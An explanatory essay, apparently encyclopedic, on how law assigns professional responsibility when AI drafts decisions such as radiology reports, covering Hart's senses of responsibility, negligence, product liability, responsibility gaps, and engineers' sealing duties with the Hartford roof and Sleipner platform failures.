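# Law's role in keeping professional responsibility human when AI enters the decision

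## How the law holds professionals responsible

Professional responsibility is the set of legal and ethical duties that doctors, lawyers, engineers, pilots and similar professionals owe to the people who rely on their judgement. Patients and passengers, for example, can seldom check the work themselves, so most legal systems allow only qualified people to do it and give those harmed by bad work several ways to hold the professional accountable. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates this arrangement because software can now produce the substance of a decision and leave a person to approve it. Some jurists argue that the law must keep that person making the decision rather than merely approving it. Their argument depends on what "responsible" means, and lawyers use the word in several senses.

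In radiology, for example, a radiologist studies an X-ray and writes a report that other doctors rely on to treat the patient. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes how radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a twelve-hospital system based in Chicago, used a model that turned the image and a few clinical details into a draft report within seconds. The radiologist checked and edited the draft, much as a senior doctor does with a trainee's, and then signed it. Average time per X-ray fell from 189 seconds to 160. Colleagues who reviewed 800 reports, without knowing which had begun as AI drafts, found no difference in accuracy.

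Companies are preparing to sell AI tools that draft radiology reports. In June, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reported that the US regulator had given Aidoc's tool a status that speeds up review. In a November statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), Harrison.ai announced the same status for its rival tool, which the regulator has not yet cleared for sale, and said that the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report.

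Suppose, then, that a draft calls a patient's lungs clear, the radiologist signs it, and a tumour was visible on the image all along.

### Senses of "responsible"

The standard account of the different meanings of "responsibility" comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Hart illustrated them with a story about a drunken sea captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him sane and so responsible for his actions. Courts then held him criminally and civilly responsible, and he remained morally responsible for the deaths. Karin Boxer's chapter in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility* matches these uses to Hart's four senses: role, cause, capacity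 and liability.

Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. Hart used "position" broadly, so if two friends go mountaineering and agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps, each has a role. The radiologist's role is to read the image competently and report what it shows. Causal responsibility means only having contributed to an outcome, so a storm or a computer program can have it as well as a person. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest testing for it by asking whether something was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. If earlier treatment would have helped the patient, both the mistaken draft and the signature pass that test. Capacity-responsibility refers to a person's powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control. Liability-responsibility is exposure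 to a sanction, which for legal liability means the duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses without being responsible in the others. A radiologist who leaves a scan unread has failed in her role, but has caused no harm if the tumour was already past treatment. If she reads an ambiguous shadow carefully and gets it wrong, she has contributed to the harm but may not be liable. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that a person can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, and Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, gives the example of an insurer who must pay for storm damage when nobody did wrong. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties or liability, because no legal system treats it as a legal person.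 A hospital or a software company is a legal person and can have both.

Answerability should be added to Hart's four senses of responsibility. A person is answerable for a decision when others can call on them to give reasons for it, and they must accept those others' judgement of the reasons. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher Antony Duff gives the example of a woman who comes home to find that someone has driven into her car. She should not blame the driver yet, but she can expect him to explain himself. Perhaps he swerved to avoid a child, or the steering failed on a car he had maintained properly. Either explanation averts blame, but by giving it he accepts that he had to answer for the damage. If he has no such explanation, he goes from being answerable to being liable.

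Duff was writing about criminal law, where the prosecution usually has to prove a guilty state of mind before the accused must answer at all. For some offences, though, the accused must answer without that proof. A British shopkeeper who sells unsafe food must answer as soon as the prosecution proves the sale, but she escapes conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. A legislature could write a similar duty for anyone who signs an AI draft, requiring the signer to explain but still allowing an excuse.

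For Gardner, responsibility in its basic form is the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself, by way of justification or excuse, even if that account fails. On this view, the radiologist who signs without looking is still answerable for trusting the software, and she can explain why she did. But she cannot explain why the shadow looked harmless, because she never judged that it did.

Scholars disagree about how much real choice people need in order to be answerable for their actions. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds at the core of Hart's book the idea, which goes back to Aristotle, that people answer for their actions because they can understand the relevant considerations and control their own behaviour. A radiologist with too little time to study the image has both abilities but little chance to use them. Peter Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016),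 argues that in public institutions the responsibility attached to a role depends on authority and power much more than on anyone's mental capacities. A minister, for instance, may have to answer for a department's mistake that she could not have spotted. If a professional's signature works like ministerial office, signing is enough to make the professional responsible, though on Hart's view it is not.

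*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) warns that giving a person a duty does not establish how much that person influenced the outcome. Where the influence was slight, some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it seems unfair to blame any person.

### Negligence, contract, discipline and loyalty

The patient with the missed tumour would most likely sue in negligence. He would have to show that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of care, and that this left him worse off. The standard is the level of skill that a court expects of a competent member of the profession, so a radiologist who did her personal best can still fall short of it. For diagnosis and treatment, British courts use the professional practice test, which is whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible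 body of medical opinion accepts as proper (Wilk, 2023, *Invitation To Treat?*). The UK Supreme Court has declined to apply the test to the doctor's role as adviser. In 2023, however, it allowed doctors to rely on medical opinion in deciding which alternative treatments are reasonable enough to need discussing, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains.

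American malpractice law also takes its standard from the custom of the profession, which AI may change. While few radiologists work from AI drafts, those who rely on them run a greater legal risk than their colleagues. Once most radiologists use them, a brief check may become the competent practice, and a court would then have little ground for calling it careless.

A contract binds only the people who made it. A patient who pays a radiologist directly can sue on their agreement, but the more important contract is usually between the company that built the AI system (the developer) and the hospital that uses it (the deployer). Two opinion pieces, KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) and AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, complain that vendors disclaim responsibility for what their systems produce. The clinician, meanwhile, reviews and signs the output.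 A disclaimer can settle whether the hospital or the vendor bears the loss, but it does not take away the patient's own claim, because the patient never agreed to it.

Licensing and discipline instead address whether a professional is fit to go on working. A licence is official permission to practise, and a regulator can suspend or withdraw it even if nobody was harmed. These proceedings do not compensate the patient. Licensing laws also create reserved decisions, which only a person, often a licensed one, may lawfully take.

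Fiduciary duty requires loyalty as well as care. Claudia Haupt's *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* (*McGill Law Journal*) traces the duty to unequal knowledge. The client lacks the adviser's knowledge and has to trust her, so the adviser must act competently and in the client's interests. A radiologist who chose an AI system to draft her reports because she held shares in its developer could breach that duty even if every report was correct. Courts apply the duty most readily to lawyers, and in some countries they apply it only sparingly to doctors.

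### The organisations around the professional

An injured patient will often prefer to sue the hospital, which has more money than the radiologist. An employer is vicariously liable for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. But if the radiologist relied on the draft as any competent colleague would have done, the radiologist was not negligent. The software cannot be negligent in its own right, so there is no negligence for which the hospital could be vicariously liable.

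Someone with a non-delegable duty may hand over the work but stays liable when another person, or a tool, does it badly. A hospital that owed its patients such a duty could not escape liability by showing that it had sent their X-rays to an outside firm. But courts recognise these duties only in certain relationships, and the patient usually still has to show that somebody failed to take proper care.

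Product liability applies to the developer. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product, usually without proof of carelessness, so the court examines the product's condition rather than the maker's conduct. Haupt notes two competing American tests for design defects. One compares the product with what consumers expect, and the other weighs its risks against its usefulness.

The radiologist's presence makes this claim harder. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, describes an American doctrine under which a skilled professional who stands between manufacturer and patient can break the chain of causation leading back to the manufacturer. The signature that makes the radiologist answerable may thus protect the company whose software wrote the draft. Tobey traces the doctrine to a general assumption that technology under human watch is safer than technology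 alone. He finds the same assumption in a 2016 statute that frees some clinical software from device regulation if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. (Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.)

The patient also cannot easily sue the programmers for malpractice. Tobey found that US courts had almost always refused to hold software engineers to a professional standard, reasoning that the field lacked uniform training, its own standards and a state licence. He expected this to change as AI took over professional work and courts looked one step up the causal chain for an accountable human. It has not changed much in radiology so far. AJMC (2026) reported in March that legal responsibility still rests largely with physicians and that software companies typically face little risk of liability.

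### Professions and AI advice

The courts' reasons for sparing programmers partly define a profession. Members of a profession share a common training and hold a licence. They also have discretion, because rules don't settle the hard cases. A doctor, for example, has to know when a textbook pattern does not fit her patient. Professionals also owe their clients a loyalty that ordinary sellers do not owe their customers.

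Haupt considers how each of these applies to AI advice. She wrote before chatbots were widely used and had mainly machine-learning tools in mind. She thinks the law should keep regulating the relationship between professional and client, and treat AI as something that enters it. As long as a licensed person supervises, most of the old rules still apply. The radiologist's licence covers the work, and she owes the patient the same loyalty as before.

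Professional discipline suits AI much less well. The threat of losing a licence may bring a careless doctor back to the accepted standard, but it will not correct a machine-learning system. Punishing the programmers makes less sense the more the system's errors come from its own learning. Haupt would therefore apply the rules to the human user and require competence with the tool. She argues that a licensed doctor who has no understanding of the technology is not qualified to supervise it.

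Courts base the standard of care on what professionals do, and Haupt leaves open what happens to that standard once AI diagnoses better than doctors. A radiologist who overruled the better system might then be negligent. Relying on AI can also weaken professional discretion. American ethics rules require a lawyer to exercise independent judgement, and some of the commentators Haupt cites think that blind reliance on a system's answer may breach those rules.

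When AI advises without a supervising professional, there is no licence-holder to discipline and no client relationship to give rise to professional duties. Haupt suggests that some of these systems should themselves be licensed before use.

Her scheme relies heavily on supervision, which can be inadequate. Human oversight means assigning a person to watch an AI system, understand its output and override it. Its familiar weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. Acceptance rates are poor evidence of this bias, because a draft accepted without changes may have been checked thoroughly or not at all. RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, described a study in which chest specialists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI reports without changes. That figure alone doesn't establish rubber-stamping. The 2026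 review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* covers a larger comparison in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of reports by radiologists. Missed findings were about as common in both, at 18.5% and 17.8%.

Porter and colleagues offer criteria for whether it is fair to give someone a role. The role should be clear and suit its context, the person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not conflict with her other duties. For the radiologist, the problem is likely to be time. Hospitals want draft reports because they save time, but Dr Hong, quoted by RSNA, observed that reviewing and revising a report can be as burdensome as writing one. Huang and colleagues found that drafts saved time with no loss of accuracy, but only about half a minute per X-ray. If a hospital counts on saving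 much more than that and still expects a full independent reading, the radiologist may be unable to fulfil both duties.

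## The argument that responsibility must stay with people

Jurists who want professionals to go on making decisions, rather than only approving them, seldom set out their whole case in one place. Assembled from several writers, it runs as follows:

1. Legal rules presuppose people who can understand them, choose whether to follow them and give reasons for the choice.
2. Professional judgement is an exercise of that ability.
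3. AI can take away a professional's choice and leave the professional with the liability.
4. Technology changes faster than statutes, so lawmakers cannot count on repairing the damage later.
5. The law must therefore protect the conditions in which professionals can choose, as well as naming somebody to pay when things go wrong.

The first four steps describe how things are, and the fifth prescribes what the law should do. The fifth follows from the others only if human choice is worth protecting, even when that means giving up other benefits, and much of the dispute is about that assumption.

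### Rules for people who can choose

William Lucy, a legal philosopher at Durham University, defends the first premise in detail in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (2024), an article in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*. He begins with how law operates. Somebody sets a standard, publishes it and attaches a penalty to breaking it. This makes sense only if the people concerned can understand the standard, control their own conduct and reason from the standard to how they should act. Lucy could order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October every year, but the order would be silly, because trees can do none of these things. For the same reason, secret, contradictory and retrospective laws are defective, since nobody can use them as a guide.

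Courts do not necessarily ask whether a particular defendant could have done better. In an earlier article, *The Death of Law* (2022), Lucy imagines a driver who causes a crash while going through a divorce, ill with flu and short of sleep. None of this is a defence to a negligence claim in English law. Lucy thinks modern law treats people as nearly identical abstract persons, unlike feudal law, which gave a baron and a serf different rights. But the modern approach also ignores a good deal about the individual defendant.

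The law sometimes holds people liable even when they were not careless. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), Roger Brownsword, a law professor at King's College London, describes how industrialisation changed the older rules. From the middle of the nineteenth century, English and American courts began to convict people without proof of intent or negligence for some offences, such as driving a vehicle without working lights. Civil law also moved towards liability without fault in some areas.

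The first premise is therefore true of law in general, which presumes that people can choose. But courts can hold people liable even when they had no real choice at the time. The premise would do little to help a radiologist defend against a negligence claim if she had too little time to study each image. A legislature or court would have to add to the ordinary rules to make her liability depend on whether she could have decided otherwise.

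### Judgement as an exercise of agency

Lucy uses "agency" to mean being aware of the world, deliberating about how to act in it and having some control over what one does. A radiologist who compares a shadow with last year's scan and decides to recommend a biopsy does all three, which seems to establish the second premise.

However, Lucy deliberately keeps this definition minimal and accepts that it fits many animals and some computer systems, including a program that turns on the heating when the temperature drops. The system that drafts the radiologist's report would then be an agent too, and the second premise could not show that a person should make the decision. Lucy instead gives priority to human agency because people, and quite possibly many animals, matter for their own sake, whereas a tool matters only for its usefulness. He also separates agency from autonomy. Drawing on the philosopher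 Harry Frankfurt, he explains autonomy as the ability to step back from one's desires and decide which to act on. A radiologist at the end of a long shift may want to accept the draft and go home, but still decide that wanting to go home is a poor reason to accept it.

In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, Brownsword connects this kind of decision with human dignity. He argues that one form of dignity lies in freely doing what one judges to be right when one could have done wrong. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, in which a digital assistant organises the life of a sales representative called Diana. Diana can consult the assistant about a moral dilemma and still make up her own mind. If she habitually lets it decide, Brownsword thinks she may be giving up the practice that a moral community depends on.

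A radiologist could use AI in either way. She could read the image first and then compare her view with the AI's draft, or she could habitually adopt the draft. But Brownsword was writing about moral decisions, and whether a shadow is a tumour is a question of fact. The second premise is more convincing when a professional has to weigh values, such as when deciding whether a frail patient should have major surgery or whether a client should settle a case that she might win.

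### Taking away the choice

A rule sets out what people ought to do but leaves them able to disobey. Brownsword contrasts rules with what he calls technological management, which means designing products, places or processes so that an unwanted act is impossible, or automating an activity so that no person takes part. In December 2018, for example, a drone near London's Gatwick airport stopped all flights for two days. Some people called for a wider no-fly zone, which is a rule. Others wanted equipment that would make flying a drone near an airport impossible.

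Lucy uses speed limits to explain the contrast. A legislator who relies on rules publishes a limit, sets a penalty and arranges enforcement. A manufacturer can instead build cars that cannot exceed the limit, so the driver need not know that a limit exists. The second method is attractive because it prevents injuries and saves the cost of trials, but people do not always accept it. In 1974 the US Congress turned against a system that immobilised a car until its occupants fastened their seat belts. Brownsword reports that the Department of Transportation had expected the system to save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year.

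To show what might be lost, Lucy imagines a country that replaces most of its private law with technology. Blockchains, which are shared digital records that can trigger payments automatically, would carry out contracts. Electronic boundaries would keep people off land they had no right to enter, and a tamper-proof register would settle who owned it. Infallible self-driving cars and AI surgeons, nurses and accountants would end negligence claims. Lucy asks whether people would have less agency if everything else stayed the same.

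Lucy's intuitive answer is yes, because nobody would any longer decide whether to keep a contract or how carefully to drive. He considers three objections:

- People freed from these chores might exercise their agency in more fulfilling ways. Lucy accepts that this could happen, but he doubts it, because the companies building the technology have so far shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy.
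- Agency might pass to the machines, so that the total stayed the same. Here Lucy relies on his claim that people matter for their own sake and tools do not, so a transfer from one to the other can still be a loss.
- Agency may not be something that anyone can count. Lucy's reply draws on the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter, who have tried to measure freedom.

Steiner's measure is F/(F + U), where F is the number of actions a person is free to perform and U is the number that other people prevent. Suppose one person can walk down a street, drink a glass of orange juice on a neighbour's premises and walk away, but an electronic boundary keeps a second person off the premises. The first scores 3/3 and the second 2/3.

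Carter adds rules to keep the count from growing too large. Tensing a finger, pulling a trigger and killing a man can be three descriptions of a single action, so they count once. Actions also have to be possible in combination. This last rule is useful for thinking about AI drafts. Each of the radiologist's options may be open on its own, because nobody stops her from studying any particular image or rejecting any particular draft. But if she cannot study every image and also finish the day's list, that combination is closed to her.

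Lucy admits that counting agency in a real society would be very complicated, and that he has said little about why agency is valuable. Much of the agency lost in his imagined country is the ability to drive carelessly or trespass, which few people would miss. He suggests that choice might be valuable whatever people do with it, but does not argue for this at length. Brownsword raises a similar doubt about his own position, since people have fitted locks to their doors for centuries without destroying anyone's capacity for moral choice. He replies that coordinated management by a state may be different, but concedes that nobody has identified when it starts to crowd out moral reasoning.

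The thought experiment supports only half of the third premise. In Lucy's imagined country, liability for negligence disappears along with the choice, because the machines never fail. The professional complains that she has lost the choice but kept the liability. Brownsword's distinction between practical options and options on paper describes her position better. On paper she can reject any draft, but if the hospital allows only enough time for a signature, she has little chance to in practice. M. C. Elish calls someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone".

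### The responsibility gap

Blaming such a person seems unfair because people usually answer for a machine only as far as they control it. If an X-ray machine works as its manual describes, the operator answers for how she uses it. If it fails in a way nobody warned her about, she has an excuse, and attention turns to the manufacturer.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, argued that machines which learn break this arrangement. He had in mind systems such as neural networks, which adjust themselves in response to data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can, in principle, predict what such a machine will do, so he concluded that neither can fairly bear responsibility for it. Society must then either stop using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that they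 will cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

This supports the third premise by explaining what is wrong with leaving liability where it was. It overstates the law, since legislatures and courts have long imposed liability on people who could not have prevented the harm. It is also disputed as a claim about moral responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap. Danaher surveys several other replies in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Sven Nyholm compares people who use autonomous machines to supervisors, who can be responsible for work they direct without controlling each movement. Daniel Tigard argues that if no human or machine is a suitable object of blame, nothing is missing, because the demand for someone to blame was mistaken.

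Nyholm's comparison fits the radiologist fairly well. She cannot predict what the software will write, but she sees the draft before anyone acts on it and can compare it with the image. As long as she can really make that comparison, she has enough control to answer for the report, however unpredictable the software is. A responsibility gap arises when checking becomes a formality. Experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers catch a machine's errors.

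### Slow statutes

The fourth premise, which lawyers call the pacing problem, is that new technologies spread within a few years, while legislatures need time to notice a difficulty, consult on it and agree on a law. For example, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978, but Parliament did not pass the Act that regulates the procedure until 1990.

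In 1980, the sociologist David Collingridge described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A hospital that has cut its radiology staff because AI drafts save time could not easily give each radiologist more time to read scans.

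Both ideas give lawmakers a reason to act early, but the dilemma is also a reason to be careful with early laws. A statute that requires a doctor's signature on every AI report might make sense while the software is unreliable, but remain in force for decades after the signature has stopped being useful.

Judges can also make law by applying old principles to new facts, and some lawyers expect existing law to adapt to AI in this way. Brownsword calls the habit of fitting new things into existing legal categories coherentism, and thinks it suits a world of "leisurely change". But courts did adapt to the railways. In an 1877 English case about a railway's printed terms, the test became whether the company had given reasonable notice of them, rather than whether the customer had actually read and agreed to them.

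That decision allowed business to continue by giving less weight to what the customer had chosen. The move to convictions without proof of fault had a similar effect. These examples suggest that the law can keep up with technology fairly well when it has to decide who bears a loss. They give less reason to think that the law can preserve real choice, and the fourth premise is stronger when the aim is to preserve choice than when it is to compensate people.

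### Protecting choice as well as compensation

The fifth step separates two tasks that liability often combines, compensating for harm and explaining it. In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission on driverless vehicles listed five possible gaps in responsibility, which Danaher summarises. There might be nobody to give a public account of the harm, nobody to blame for it and nobody to pay for it. There might also be nobody with a duty to prevent future harm, and nobody who tries to become the kind of person who takes responsibility for what machines do. An insurer can fill the payment gap by compensating a patient whose tumour was missed, but that does not explain why the hospital missed it.

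To fill the other gaps, the law would have to make sure that someone had the means to decide. The radiologist would need enough time to read the image, enough training to recognise the software's typical mistakes, and the authority to overrule it without being penalised for working slowly.

The premises suggest that it is unfair to take away a professional's choice and leave her fully liable, but they do not quite establish that the law must give the choice back. A legislature could remove the unfairness either by restoring the choice or by lifting the liability and letting the machine decide. The argument favours restoring the choice only if it assumes that choice is valuable in itself.

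Brownsword's conclusions are more permissive than the fifth step. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, he says regulators must protect three things: the conditions for human life, the conditions in which people can form and pursue their own plans, and the conditions for moral choice. In *Law, Technology, and Our Governance Dilemma* (2024), he accepts that people have good reasons to be dissatisfied with law that humans administer, and that many of its faults come from human nature. He considers both tools that would assist people and tools that would replace them, and his one firm requirement is that technology should not undermine the conditions that any viable group of human agents needs. A country could fully automate the reading of X-rays and still meet that requirement, provided its people had enough other occasions to choose.

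### Tragic choices

John Danaher, a legal philosopher, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor may have two patients, aged 80 and 50, and be able to save only one. She has a duty to both. Whichever patient she saves, her duty to the other remains, and she may feel for years that she failed the one who died. Danaher calls such decisions tragic choices and thinks they are common wherever people have to divide scarce resources.

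People deal with them in three ways, and each has a drawback. They can convince themselves that there was no real conflict, which means ignoring the truth. They can accept responsibility and suffer guilt, as well as blame from people who would have chosen differently. Or they can pass the decision to someone else, who then bears the burden. Danaher's example is the content moderators who look at disturbing posts so that other Facebook users do not have to.

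A machine could make the choice without suffering, but the doctor gets no relief if people then look for someone to blame for the machine's decision. Danaher argues that society has to accept the responsibility gap to get that relief. He limits the proposal to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take account of the conflicting values. He also wants people to make enough decisions themselves to stay in practice.

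The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation reduces responsibility at all. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, he would hold them as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. The farmers may be right to use an arbitrator even if his division of the field is open to criticism. If a machine's decision causes serious and unexpected harm, Danaher would compensate the victims from a social insurance fund instead of making an individual liable.

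Defenders of human responsibility can accept much of this. People are often too quick to blame, and nobody should ruin a doctor's career over a choice with no good option. But being answerable for a decision is different from being to blame for it, as Antony Duff's example of the damaged car showed. A doctor could explain why she saved one patient and not the other, and her colleagues could accept the explanation without punishing her. If people blamed her unfairly, the remedy would be to judge her more fairly, and the dead patient's family would still have someone who could explain the decision.

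The comparison with the arbitrator is also of limited help, because the farmers can ask him why he drew the boundary where he did. Danaher would sometimes prefer an opaque system because it conceals how it weighed the competing values. He acknowledges the danger that companies will use complicated software to disguise their own decisions, which some philosophers call agency laundering. One of their examples is Facebook, which denied responsibility after its automated system had made anti-Semitic advertising categories available. Danaher's safeguard is to discuss openly, before a machine takes over, whether the choice is really a tragic one. That discussion needs people who can give reasons for handing over the decision.

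His argument covers only cases where a professional sacrifices one duty to another. It doesn't cover a radiologist who misses a visible tumour, because her mistake was in reading the image.

### Good outcomes, whoever decides

Most patients care about a doctor's judgement only because it helps them get better. If software made fewer mistakes than doctors and a fund promptly compensated everyone the software harmed, a law that kept doctors in charge would cause avoidable deaths for the sake of a principle. This objection gets stronger as AI improves. beck-aktuell's *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), a German review, marks the thirtieth anniversary of a book by the British jurist Richard Susskind, who now looks ahead to a future in which humans make more errors than AI.

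The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix answered this view in *Ask an AI*, a 2017 essay for The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales. She first states the view fairly, saying that if automation makes services cheaper, better and more accountable, short-sighted or self-interested objections should not stand in its way. She then asks whether a lawyer differs from a mountain guide, who also has expert knowledge and holds the client's life in his hands.

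Delacroix answers that a professional's clients are vulnerable in a different way from a climbing guide's. A climber depends on the guide for safety, but the guide does not usually affect how she understands herself. Someone facing divorce, prosecution, sudden poverty or serious illness may lose control of how she presents herself to others, and even of who she takes herself to be. Professionals can change the course of such a crisis. Delacroix argues that this gives them a special responsibility that no computer system can meet, and that society should not replace them entirely even if the results would be good.

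Delacroix asserts that a computer could never meet this responsibility but doesn't prove it. Her argument also fits some professional work much better than the rest. A divorce lawyer may spend months with a client whose life is falling apart, but many patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan. Delacroix distinguishes between occupations, but it might be better to distinguish, within each profession, between work that shapes a client's life and work that mainly requires accuracy.

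Delacroix's stronger objection to the outcome-based view is that measuring outcomes requires some agreement about which outcomes are good, and people disagree about values and revise them. A divorcing client may want the house, a quick settlement or a tolerable relationship with her former husband, and may not know which matters most until she has talked it through. Delacroix fears that machines will simplify these decisions so well that people take what she calls "moral holidays" and lose the ability to decide for themselves. Even if an AI adviser asked the client what she wanted, a system with fixed assumptions about good results might settle the question for her, and fewer and fewer professionals might be able to notice.

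This argument gives little reason to keep a human reader for a routine X-ray if software reads it more accurately, since almost everyone agrees that finding the tumour is the better outcome. To justify keeping one, a defender would have to show that the human reader catches errors the software misses, or that patients would accept more mistakes to have a person who can explain the result.

### Professional self-interest

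Those who argue that only professionals should decide are often professionals themselves. Reserving decisions for them keeps competitors out and helps to keep fees high, and software that drafts a sound will for a few pounds threatens the income of solicitors who draw up wills. Delacroix mentions self-interested objections only in passing, but she was writing on the website of a professional body, and she imagines lawyers using such a body to restrict the AI systems that might replace them. A sceptic could fairly ask whether lawyers find the argument persuasive partly because it protects their own work.

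The suspicion does not refute any of the premises, because a self-interested person can still have a sound argument. But it is a reason to ask whether the person making the decision must hold a licence, which the premises do not show. They support only having a capable person who makes the decision and can give reasons for it. A trained employee of the company that runs the software could do that, if she had the time and the authority. The case for a licence needs further reasons, such as the common training, discipline and duty of loyalty that Claudia Haupt describes.

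The details of a law can also show whose interests it serves. A law meant to protect judgement should specify what the professional must be able to see, how much time she must have and what happens when she disagrees with the machine. A law that requires only a licensed person's signature secures the fee whether or not that person has read the document. It also makes the service more expensive, so some clients will go without advice from either a lawyer or a machine.

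## Engineers who sign designs calculated by software

American engineering rules forbid engineers from signing work they have not read or directed. A professional engineer holds a state licence and has a seal, a stamp with the engineer's name and licence number. Officials commonly refuse to approve plans for a large building without this seal. An engineer who applies it certifies that he or she was in "responsible charge" of the work. Engineers have relied on computer calculation for about half a century, so the profession has had a long time to work out what they should do before signing a result that software produced.

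### The seal and responsible charge

The model law that state licensing boards share defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, adds that the engineer must take part from conception to completion and must either make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings without having been involved in the design does not count.

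State rules add detail. In North Carolina, according to a summary by the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026), the engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and the authority to change or reject it at any stage. The engineer must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, which is close to a definition of answerability. New Jersey's rule, *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1*, requires engineers to keep records showing that they supervised their subordinates.

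None of this requires the engineer to do every calculation. Florida's licensing board, FBPE, allows firms to send drafting and analysis to other states or overseas, as long as a Florida engineer oversees the work and reviews and seals the result.

An engineer who seals work without being in charge of it can face discipline even if the building stands. North Carolina's board can restrict the engineer's area of practice, order further education or require a new examination, and boards can suspend or revoke a licence. But NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions* counts 53 US states and territories that exempt some engineering work from licensing.

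### The Hartford roof

The Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, had a steel roof of 91 by 110 metres. It was a space frame, in which diagonal bars join an upper and a lower grid. The engineers chose an unusual layout to save money and used the best computer analysis of the day to confirm that it was safe. Early on 18 January 1978, during heavy snow, the roof fell 25 metres to the arena floor. Thousands of basketball fans had left a few hours earlier, and nobody was hurt.

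*Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws on the report by the city's investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates. The engineers' simplified computer model of the roof included the two grids and the main diagonals but left out the smaller bars that were supposed to brace the upper grid. It also placed the roof's weight only on the main joints, although some of the posts that held up the roof panels rested on the middle of a bar and bent it.

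The analysis therefore missed buckling, in which a bar under compression bows sideways and gives way. An ideal bar buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the distance between braces. Doubling L cuts the load to a quarter. The designers had assumed a brace every 4.57 metres, but some bars had none for 9.14 metres, which alone reduced their capacity by 75% (Martin, 1999, *Hartford Civic Center Arena Roof Collapse*). The investigators calculated that the worst-placed bars were overloaded by 852%. The roof collapsed under about half the load it should have been able to carry.

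A second firm of investigators agreed the design contained gross errors but thought the bars had twisted rather than bowed. The design engineers disputed the Lev Zetlin report, and a consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard.

The engineers could have discovered the mistake without more computing. While the frame was still on the ground, inspectors told them that parts of it were sagging too much. Once in position, the frame sagged twice as far as the program had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. A subcontractor then found that his panels would not fit the distorted frame, and the project manager told him to deal with it or answer for the delay. A year after completion, a member of the public reported the sag, and the engineers and the contractor assured the city that the roof was fine.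 The city had also skipped the independent review it usually required for projects of this size.

These engineers could have decided otherwise, but it is less clear that anyone was held accountable for the decision. A construction manager oversaw the project's five subcontracts. He refused to pay for a structural engineer to inspect the work and said he would inspect it himself. After the collapse, he denied responsibility on the grounds that the fault lay in the design. The parties settled out of court six years later, so no judge ruled on who had been responsible for the roof as a whole. Martin and Delatte mention no action against anyone's licence.

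The same gap in responsibility can exist even when every drawing has a seal. The State of Minnesota describes a case in which one engineer took responsibility for a structure's foundations and another for its precast concrete parts. A review found that no engineer was in charge of the complete structure.

### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, designed to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. Norwegian Contractors was building the base in a fjord near Stavanger for Statoil, the state oil company. The base had 24 large cells, with small triangular spaces called tricells between them. The tricells were open at the top and filled with water as the builders lowered the base, so their walls had to resist the pressure. On 23 August 1991 a tricell wall failed. The 22 people on board escaped, and the base sank within 18 minutes. *Failure of an Offshore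 Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

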